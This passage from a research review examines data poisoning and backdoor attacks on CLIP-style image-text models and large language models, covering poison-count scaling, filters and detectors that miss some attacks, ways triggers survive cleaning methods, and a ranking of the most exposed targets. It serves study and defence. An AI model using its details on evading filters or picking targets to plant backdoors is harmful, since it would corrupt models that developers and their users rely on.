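Yao and colleagues also held the poison rate fixed while changing the size of the dataset, but found the opposite. On both CC3M and YFCC, success rose quickly as the number of poisoned pairs grew and then levelled off. They interpret this as evidence that that number matters most. A rising success rate at a fixed poison rate implies an exponent below 1, but does not show that it is 0.

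The two studies may disagree because their attacks face different amounts of competition from clean data. When Yang and colleagues halved COCO, they halved every class, so false pairs remained the same share of all boat captions. In contrast, few clean pairs compete directly with a made-up trigger word or a single outside image, however large the dataset is.

This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit all the results. The checkerboard patch appears in no clean image, yet 75 patched images still became somewhat less effective once the dataset grew beyond a million pairs. The target images in the CC3M and YFCC experiments also came from outside the training data, and the larger dataset still seemed to weaken the poison. Clean pairs may weaken the attack indirectly by training the encoder to respond more strongly to what an image shows.

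Other fixed-rate results are not very informative because the attacks already succeeded close to 100% of the time. An attack with more poison than it needs will succeed at every dataset size, whatever the exponent is. For example, Huang and colleagues' patch worked almost every time at a poisoning rate of 0.01% on CC3M, CC12M and RedCaps.

### Larger encoders

Among small models, larger ones appear to be easier to backdoor. Carlini and Terzis reduced the size of their model and measured the z-score again. The attack never worked on a model with one million parameters. With five million, z-scores ranged from 0.3 to 5.4 across training runs. With 30 million, the attack worked every time, with z-scores between 5.1 and 5.9.

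A very small model may not have enough capacity to learn the patch along with everything else in the data. The larger models were also more accurate, so model size may matter mainly because better models learn all associations, including false ones, more reliably. If so, the trend might level off once a model is large enough to learn the patch easily.

The largest model in the experiment had 30 million parameters, far fewer than current encoders. The image encoders released with SigLIP 2 range from 86 million to about one billion. The z-score was also near its maximum at 30 million parameters, so a larger model could hardly have scored much higher. A useful test at current sizes would measure how few poisoned pairs are needed to attack each model.

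Results from larger encoders are consistent with the attack still working, but they don't measure the minimum number of poisoned pairs it needs. Yang and colleagues attacked three of CLIP's image encoders and found little difference in how highly the unwanted pictures ranked. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) used the same amount of poison, 1,500 of 500,000 pairs, to backdoor CLIP's ViT-B/32 and the much larger ViT-L/14. Both studies fine-tuned already trained models with a fairly high share of poison, which could hide a difference in that minimum.

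### Stronger training objectives

Developers also improve models by changing the training objective, which can make a backdoor harder to remove. *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-Training Objective* (Verma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) compared the ordinary image-text loss alone with the same loss plus a self-supervised loss, which compares images with images and captions with captions. CleanCLIP's defence uses this kind of self-supervised loss. SigLIP 2 also uses self-supervised losses, but different ones.

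They trained ResNet-50 models from scratch on CC3M and on six million pairs from CC12M. In each dataset, 0.05% of the pairs carried a patch and a caption about a banana, and every backdoor succeeded more than 99% of the time. They then applied CleanCLIP's defence with 100,000 clean pairs. They counted a model as clean if its attack success rate fell to 5% or less, and looked for the clean model with the highest accuracy. The table shows ImageNet accuracy before and after cleaning.

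| Training data | Training objective | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million pairs | Image-text loss | 16.00% | 16.49% |
| 3 million pairs | With self-supervised loss | 17.04% | 14.16% |
| 6 million pairs | Image-text loss | 23.76% | 24.04% |
| 6 million pairs | With self-supervised loss | 23.86% | 13.05% |

Removing the backdoor did not reduce the accuracy of models trained only with the image-text loss. With the combined loss, it reduced accuracy by 17% on the smaller dataset and 45% on the larger one. The combined loss normally gives higher accuracy, but Verma and colleagues chose models with similar starting accuracy, so a difference in overall quality is unlikely to explain the result.

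They found the same pattern with matched captions, where cleaning raised accuracy by 10% with the image-text loss and lowered it by 16% with the combined loss. When they instead planted the backdoor by fine-tuning OpenAI's CLIP, cleaning lowered accuracy by 17% with the image-text loss and 33% with the combined loss. In that test, the combined loss made the backdoor harder to remove even though it also made it slightly harder to plant, with the attack succeeding 90% of the time instead of 99%.

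The result may depend as much on the defence as on the strength of the objective. The defence's self-supervised loss is new to a model trained only with the image-text loss, and it forces the embeddings to change. A model that used this loss throughout training learned the backdoor while already satisfying it, so the defence has less to change. A different defence might work equally well on both kinds of model. The two groups also used different batch sizes, 256 and 128, which could have affected the results.

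The experiment also provides little evidence about how much poison a larger dataset requires, because the researchers doubled the poison along with the data and all the attacks already had success rates near 100%.

### The language-model result

The clearest evidence that an attack needs a constant number of poisoned samples comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per parameter, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They spread 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, each containing ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

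The measure of success was how much less predictable a model's output became after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, all the models produced gibberish in response to the trigger, and with 100 none did. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

If every model needed between 100 and 250 documents, the number needed grew by a factor of at most 2.5 while the data grew about 22-fold. These results therefore imply an exponent of at most about 0.3, much lower than the value of 1 or more that the CC3M and YFCC results suggest.

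In the main comparison, larger models were also trained on more data, so their ability to learn from fewer examples might have offset the dilution. To separate the two effects, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smallest models on half and twice the usual amount of text. The attack remained about as effective, but this test covers only a fourfold range of data at each of the two sizes.

They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach an 80% success rate, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. They fitted a formula to the results in which the required number grows roughly as $\log \log n$, where $n$ is the dataset size. By that formula, 100 times as much data raises the number by only about 17%. They warn that other formulas could fit the same points.

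The learning rate mattered much more. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the required count from 20 to 90. Differences in training settings between laboratories could therefore easily outweigh the effect of dataset size, which is another reason for caution about the CLIP comparisons.

### Why it may not apply to CLIP

A language model gets more training from each poisoned document than a CLIP-style model gets from a poisoned image-caption pair. The 250 poisoned documents each contained 400 to 900 tokens of gibberish after the trigger, and the model learned to predict every token, which gave it roughly 160,000 examples in total. A poisoned pair gives a CLIP-style model one false match per pass through the training data, although the model usually makes many passes.

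The attacker's goal was also easier in the language-model experiment. Almost any gibberish counted as a success, whereas an attack on CLIP has to move an image closer to one class description than to hundreds of others. Souly and colleagues also tested a more specific backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. They leave open whether more complex behaviour requires more poisoned examples.

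The trigger was a rare phrase that clean text would almost never contain. The closest equivalent in CLIP is a patch or a made-up word, so the result is weaker evidence about attacks where the poisoned captions compete with many true ones, such as the attack that linked boats to dogs.

Even in language models, whether a constant number of poisoned examples is enough depends on when they appear in training. When Souly and colleagues put them all at the start of fine-tuning, enough clean data afterwards reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero. CLIP's repeated passes over its training data should help the attacker, because each pass includes the poison again.

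Model size may matter too. Carlini and Terzis used the same model, a ResNet-50, on both CC3M and YFCC, but developers who collect more data usually train larger models. Larger language models seem to learn bad behaviour from less data, as Bowen et al. found in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* when they fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. If the same is true of image encoders, the number of poisoned examples needed in practice could stay nearly constant as datasets grow, even though more data alone would weaken the attack.

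Researchers have not settled the question for language models either. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) proposes that the scaling exponents depend on the training regime, so even one kind of model may not have a single exponent. The paper also describes other recent work that models the damage as a function of the share of training data that is poisoned.

### An experiment that would settle it

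No one appears to have published a test on 100 million or more image-text pairs in 2025 or 2026. The one model trained on LAION-400M is still the only direct evidence at that scale.

A better test would train the same encoder on nested subsets of one dataset, for example 3, 15, 75 and 375 million pairs, so that caption style stays the same. Each subset could include attacks on many unrelated images, with three to 1,000 poisoned pairs per image. The highest counts would appear only in the larger subsets, to keep poison rare. Researchers would then find the count at which half the attacks succeed for each subset size. That count would be the same at every size if attacks need a fixed number of poisoned pairs, but 125 times as high in the largest subset as in the smallest if they need a fixed fraction of the data. Even a few models could be enough to detect a difference that large.

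Carlini and Terzis needed about 100 GPU-hours to train a model on CC3M and 600 on YFCC. At that rate per image-text pair, training one model of each size would take roughly 16,000 to 19,000 GPU-hours, less than twice what they used for a single graph of backdoor success rates. Testing backdoors would take more compute, because each backdoor needs its own model.

The experiment would need a second series in which the encoder grows with the data, to show whether larger models offset the dilution. A third could keep the number of clean captions about the target class fixed while the rest of the dataset grows. If the number of poisoned examples required then stopped rising, competition from those captions would be the cause of the earlier increase, and a dataset's total size would be a poor predictor of its resistance to poisoning.

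## How serious the threat is in practice

An attack through web data works only if the poison enters the training data, gets through filtering, is learned and lasts through any later training. The attacker must then gain something from the result. Researchers have studied the learning step most, usually by adding poison to CC3M and training on all of the data, so their counts of poisoned pairs don't include those an attacker would lose during collection and filtering.

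Let $M^*$ again be the number of poisoned pairs the model must train on for the attack to work. If a share $a$ of the attacker's pairs enters the dataset and filters remove a share $r$ of those, the attacker must supply

$$
M = \frac{M^*}{a\,(1-r)} .
$$

If a backdoor needs 300 poisoned pairs to work and a filter removes 97.4% of poisoned pairs, the attacker would have to plant about 11,500, even if every planted pair enters the dataset before filtering.

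### Getting into the data

For public lists of image addresses, $a$ can be close to 1. Carlini and colleagues showed that controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M would have cost less than $60 a year. For the threat to be serious, somebody must still train an important model on a fresh download of an old list.

For private datasets, $a$ is unknown. Anyone can publish captioned pictures, but a company may never crawl them, and outsiders cannot check whether it did. No one appears to have measured how often pictures published to poison a dataset end up in a company's training set.

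### What similarity filters remove

Many pipelines score how well each image fits its caption and discard the pairs with low scores. *VL-Dedup* (2026) describes several versions. LAION applied a fixed threshold to CLIP's similarity score, Data Filtering Networks train a separate model to score the pairs, and T-MARS hides any text inside the image before scoring it.

TraceGuard (Li et al.) measures the fraction $r$ of poisoned pairs that a CLIP similarity filter removes when it also discards about 5% of the clean pairs. The last column is $1/(1-r)$, the number of poisoned pairs an attacker must plant for each one that survives.

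| Attack | Poison removed | Planted pairs per survivor |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | 100% | none survived |
| BadCLIP | 97.7% | 44 |
| Patch backdoor | 97.4% | 38 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7% | 16 |
| BadCLIP++ | 26.3% | 1.4 |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 9.1% | 1.1 |
| C² Attack (concept confusion) | 1.1% | 1.0 |

A basic filter removes nearly all the poison in Carlini and Terzis's two original attacks because the poisoned captions are plainly false. It does much worse against BadCLIP++, which keeps part of the true caption. The BadCLIP figure is doubtful, because Li and colleagues also report a test in which filtering by similarity score caught at most 13% of the poison from any of five attacks, including BadCLIP, while discarding 5% of the clean data.

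Catching every poisoned pair is much harder than catching most of them. In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated that a similarity filter on CC3M would have to discard 34% of the clean data to catch every poisoned pair from a patch backdoor, 65% for BadCLIP and 46% on average over nine attacks. The few poisoned pairs with high similarity scores matter because a targeted attack can sometimes succeed with three poisoned pairs.

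Discarding 46% of the data for security may be acceptable, since some developers discard more than that to improve quality. In *Trust the Model* (2025), a small vision-language model scored 20,000 pairs from CC3M and CC12M, and the researchers kept about 3,500. They did not test the filter on poisoned data. A filter this strict would probably remove most false captions, but any poisoned pairs it missed would make up a larger share of the remaining data. If all 300 poisoned pairs survived while three million clean pairs were reduced to 525,000, the poison rate would rise from 0.01% to about 0.06%.

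### Duplicates, balancing and new captions

There seem to be no published measurements of how much poison the other common steps remove, but their likely effects can be inferred from how they work.

Removing duplicate images should work best against targeted poisoning, because the attack repeats one photograph and a thousand copies could be reduced to one. Yang and colleagues, who developed RoCLIP, point out that slight changes to the copies can defeat simple duplicate removal. Methods that compare embeddings should be harder to evade. Removing duplicates does little against a backdoor, because the poisoned images share only the trigger.

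Balancing limits how many pairs any one subject contributes. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, OpenAI collected CLIP's data by searching for text that matched one of about 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. If a query matched two million pairs, keeping 20,000 at random would leave about three of 300 poisoned pairs. But 400 million pairs over 500,000 queries is an average of 800 per query, so most queries must have been far below the limit, and balancing would have removed no poisoned pairs about those subjects. An attacker would do best with a subject common enough for the model to learn well, but not so common that balancing discards most of its pairs.

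Whether rewriting captions removes poison depends on what the new captions are based on. LaCLIP, one of the methods that *VL-Dedup* covers, gives the old caption to a language model, so a false caption about a banana would probably still mention a banana. VeCLIP and Recap-DataComp-1B use vision-language models to write captions from the images. An image of a dog with a trigger patch would then get a caption about a dog, and the false link would disappear. Matched-caption poison would survive because its captions were already true.

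### Detectors built to find poison

Two detectors from 2026 remove more poison than a similarity score, but both have trouble with small attacks. TraceGuard's average of 98.4% does not mean that it reliably stops attacks. It found 91.3% of the ToxicTextCLIP poison, but the attack succeeded 94.0% of the time after filtering, compared with 93.1% before. In a separate test, Li and colleagues removed only the poisoned pairs that TraceGuard had detected, and the attack still succeeded 79.0% of the time. Removing all the poison reduced this to 1.6%. The attack evidently used many more poisoned pairs than it needed.

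TraceGuard missed the BadCLIP++ poison at all four tested poison rates below 5%. On unpoisoned data, it discarded 5% to 10% of each single-source dataset and 20% of a mixed one.

Chen and colleagues developed the other detector, CASCADE, which reduced the average success rate of nine backdoor attacks from 80.4% to 0.12%. It takes the 100 pairs whose images and captions disagree most, treats them as examples of poison, and looks for other pairs with similar captions. This worked at a poison rate of 0.5%, which would be 15,000 pairs in CC3M. If an attack used only three pairs, ordinary captioning errors would fill the rest of the 100, and CASCADE would probably look for captions similar to those errors instead of the poison.

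Published detection rates can also change greatly when another team runs the test. Chen and colleagues found that the local-outlier method of Huang and colleagues could catch every pair with a patch while losing 2% of the clean data. Li and colleagues, apparently testing the same method, report that it caught 4.8% of such pairs.

### Stopping the model from learning the poison

Experiments have clearly shown that CLIP-style models can learn from poisoned examples in their training data, at least in datasets of a few million pairs. RoCLIP and SafeCLIP, which change the training process to prevent this, stopped most or all targeted attacks in their developers' tests.

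Defenses can reduce accuracy on clean images. Chen and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 45.1% with RoCLIP, compared with 58.9% for undefended models. Singh and colleagues found a similar drop, from 57.5% to 47.4%, and a plain patch still triggered the backdoor 75.1% of the time. However, they applied RoCLIP to a model that was already poisoned, although its developers designed it for pretraining.

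SafeCLIP has difficulty telling safe pairs from risky ones. Zhang and colleagues report that at a poison rate of 0.5%, its approach put more than 70% of the clean data in the risky group. Yang and colleagues, who developed SafeCLIP, tested it only up to 0.15%. Even 0.15% is well above the rate a web attacker would be likely to reach in a large dataset, so the problem may matter more for small datasets.

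### Lasting through later training

A backdoor learned in pretraining can survive a good deal of ordinary training. *CleanCLIP* reports that the patch still worked 99.8% of the time after a poisoned model was trained further on 100,000 clean pairs with the usual image-text loss. By contrast, Yang, He and colleagues used fine-tuning to plant a false link between sheep and aeroplanes, and it disappeared after 50 steps of further training. Poison present from the start may be harder to remove, but the two experiments also differed in attack type and training settings.

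By contrast, the patch never worked after the image encoder was trained as a classifier for ten passes over 50,000 correctly labelled ImageNet pictures. Training on only 5,000 pictures also removed the backdoor, but the resulting classifier was poor. A company that adapts CLIP this way might therefore remove a backdoor without knowing it was there, but one that freezes the encoder, as many builders of vision-language models do, would keep it.

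CleanCLIP, one of several methods for removing backdoors, compares images with heavily altered copies of themselves. It reduced the success rate of a patch trigger from 99.9% to 10.5%. Singh and colleagues suspected that this worked partly because the alterations resembled the random noise in standard triggers. When they replaced the noise in the patch with coloured stripes, the success rate after CleanCLIP rose from 14.2% to 62.3%. Adding stripes to the alterations helped against another striped trigger but not against a text watermark.

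Perturb and Recover, an alternative defense, reduced the success rate of the noise patch to 6.3% and the watermark to 18.1%. It also works with synthetic image-text pairs, so the model's owner does not need a trusted set of real data. CleanCLIP relied on a copy of CC3M that had to be assumed clean.

In *InverTune* (2026), Sun, Li and colleagues looked for a single change to the pixels that misleads the model on many different pictures. Such a change tends to make a backdoored model predict the attacker's target class, which reveals the target. They then reconstructed the trigger and retrained only the neurons that responded to it most. This lowered BadCLIP's success rate from 98.4% to 0.5%. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), a related method for CLIP models with learned prompts, reduced success rates to below 10% by training on reconstructed triggers.

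Chen and colleagues also report that BadCLIP survives CleanCLIP, but their figures for BadCLIP and four other triggers match those of Liang and colleagues, so their result is probably not independent confirmation.

Cleaning a model with CleanCLIP or Perturb and Recover makes a backdoor less of a threat, but either method lowered the accuracy of Singh and colleagues' models by about four percentage points. An owner who sees no sign of an attack has little reason to accept that loss.

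### Reported incidents

None of the following reports describes a confirmed attack on a CLIP-style model through its training data.

Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and lists four prominent cases. Two involve manipulation outside the laboratory. Users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to misbehave in 2016, and the Russian-linked Pravda network placed material in sources that language models may learn from or search. The third was a research study on doses of the drug warfarin. The fourth, concerning Wikipedia and LAION in 2023, appears to refer to work by Carlini and colleagues, who altered only their own copy of LAION-400M.

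In April 2026, the OECD's incident monitor published an AI-generated summary of reports about a covert trade in data poisoning in China (OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026)). The reports concern language models and other generative AI. If accurate, they show that people will pay for poisoning when it can change a popular chatbot's answers, but they provide little evidence about image encoders.

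In *Data poisoning*, the security company Vectra AI says it found no figure for how often poisoning happens in any analyst report or survey it checked. It still describes the threat as no longer theoretical, citing malware that researchers found in a popular Hugging Face model repository in May 2026. Malware in a model repository is a different problem from false training data, though both exploit people's willingness to download models from strangers.

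The lack of confirmed cases is only moderate evidence that attacks are rare. A targeted attack changes the model's result for one picture, and that change would look like an ordinary mistake. Outsiders also cannot search private training sets for the cause.

### The case for worry and the case for doubt

Government bodies take the threat seriously. In May 2025, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Britain, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance, *AI Data Security*. It warns specifically about split-view poisoning through expired domains, according to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*. In a presentation for the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev said large-scale poisoning is feasible and takes about 0.001% of the data. The UK's AI Security Institute stresses that almost anyone can publish the content needed for an attack,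 though it was writing about language models.

Hershkovitz says that poisoning can stay dormant until a crisis and that defence needs many more resources than attack. Sun and colleagues emphasise how widely developers reuse public encoders.

The sceptical case is harder to attribute to particular people, but parts of it come from researchers who study poisoning. Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers who ran the 250-document experiment on language models thought the behaviour they had planted was unlikely to pose significant risks in frontier models. The reviewers of Carlini and colleagues' paper doubted that it revealed a new kind of weakness. Sceptics can also point to the lack of confirmed attacks, the secrecy of companies' data pipelines and the uncertain benefit to an attacker.

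Low cost and uncertain success are compatible. If $p$ is the probability that an attack passes every stage, $V$ its value to the attacker when it works and $C$ its cost, the attack is worthwhile when

$$
pV > C .
$$

Suppose the attacker has a 50% chance of success at each of four stages: entry, filtering, learning and later training. The overall chance of success, $p$, is then about 6%, and a $60 attack is worthwhile if success is worth more than about $1,000. These odds are invented, but they show why uncertainty alone would not deter everyone. The attacker's time and the wait for a new model probably matter more than the price of the domains.

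The strongest reason to doubt that the threat is serious is that an attacker can often get the same result without poisoning anything. Sun and colleagues describe AdvCLIP, an earlier method that creates a single patch to mislead an ordinary CLIP model across many tasks. Anyone who can download the encoder can test such a patch immediately, while a poisoner may wait a year to learn whether the attack worked.

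Poisoning still has advantages in some situations. A targeted attack can make a model misread a picture that the attacker never alters after training, such as another company's logo. A backdoor also lets the attacker choose a simple trigger, such as a harmless-looking sticker, instead of whatever pattern happens to fool the model.

An attacker who can persuade people to download an altered encoder avoids most of these uncertainties and doesn't need to get anything past a web crawler or somebody else's filter. *CleanCLIP* fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP on 500,000 pairs, including 1,500 with a patch, and the backdoor worked 94.6% of the time with little loss of accuracy. For a developer choosing a model from an unknown publisher, an altered encoder is probably a greater danger than a few false captions on the web.

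### The most plausible targets

No study appears to rank targets by risk, so the following order is a judgement based on how easily an attacker could add data and what they would gain.

Specialised models trained on small datasets are probably the most exposed. A hundred poisoned pairs are 0.5% of a dataset of 20,000 but 0.000025% of one with 400 million. An online marketplace that trains a product classifier on its sellers' listings would be a natural target, because sellers supply both the pictures and the descriptions and can profit from a wrong category. Filters that use a general-purpose model to score how well images match their text may also work badly on specialised material, such as medical scans, that was rare in that model's training data. The attacker's main obstacle is finding out which data the developer will use.

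Attackers have an obvious reason to target moderation filters, and they can add a trigger to their own uploads to evade them. Carlini and colleagues instead made a filter block harmless pictures. Evading a filter like Stable Diffusion's could be harder, because the trigger must move the picture away from every forbidden concept on the filter's list. Altering the picture until the filter accepts it may also be easier than poisoning the training data, especially if the filter uses a public encoder.

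Brand and person recognition are more limited targets because targeted poisoning affects one exact image. A logo is therefore easier to target than a person, whose photos vary. A small company's logo is easier to target than a famous one, because the famous one has many correct captions in the training data.

General image search is probably the least attractive of these targets, because many other pictures compete for the top results and users can see when the results are wrong. People who want to manipulate search results already have older methods, such as the link farms and content spam that Hershkovitz describes, and can find out within days or weeks whether these work.
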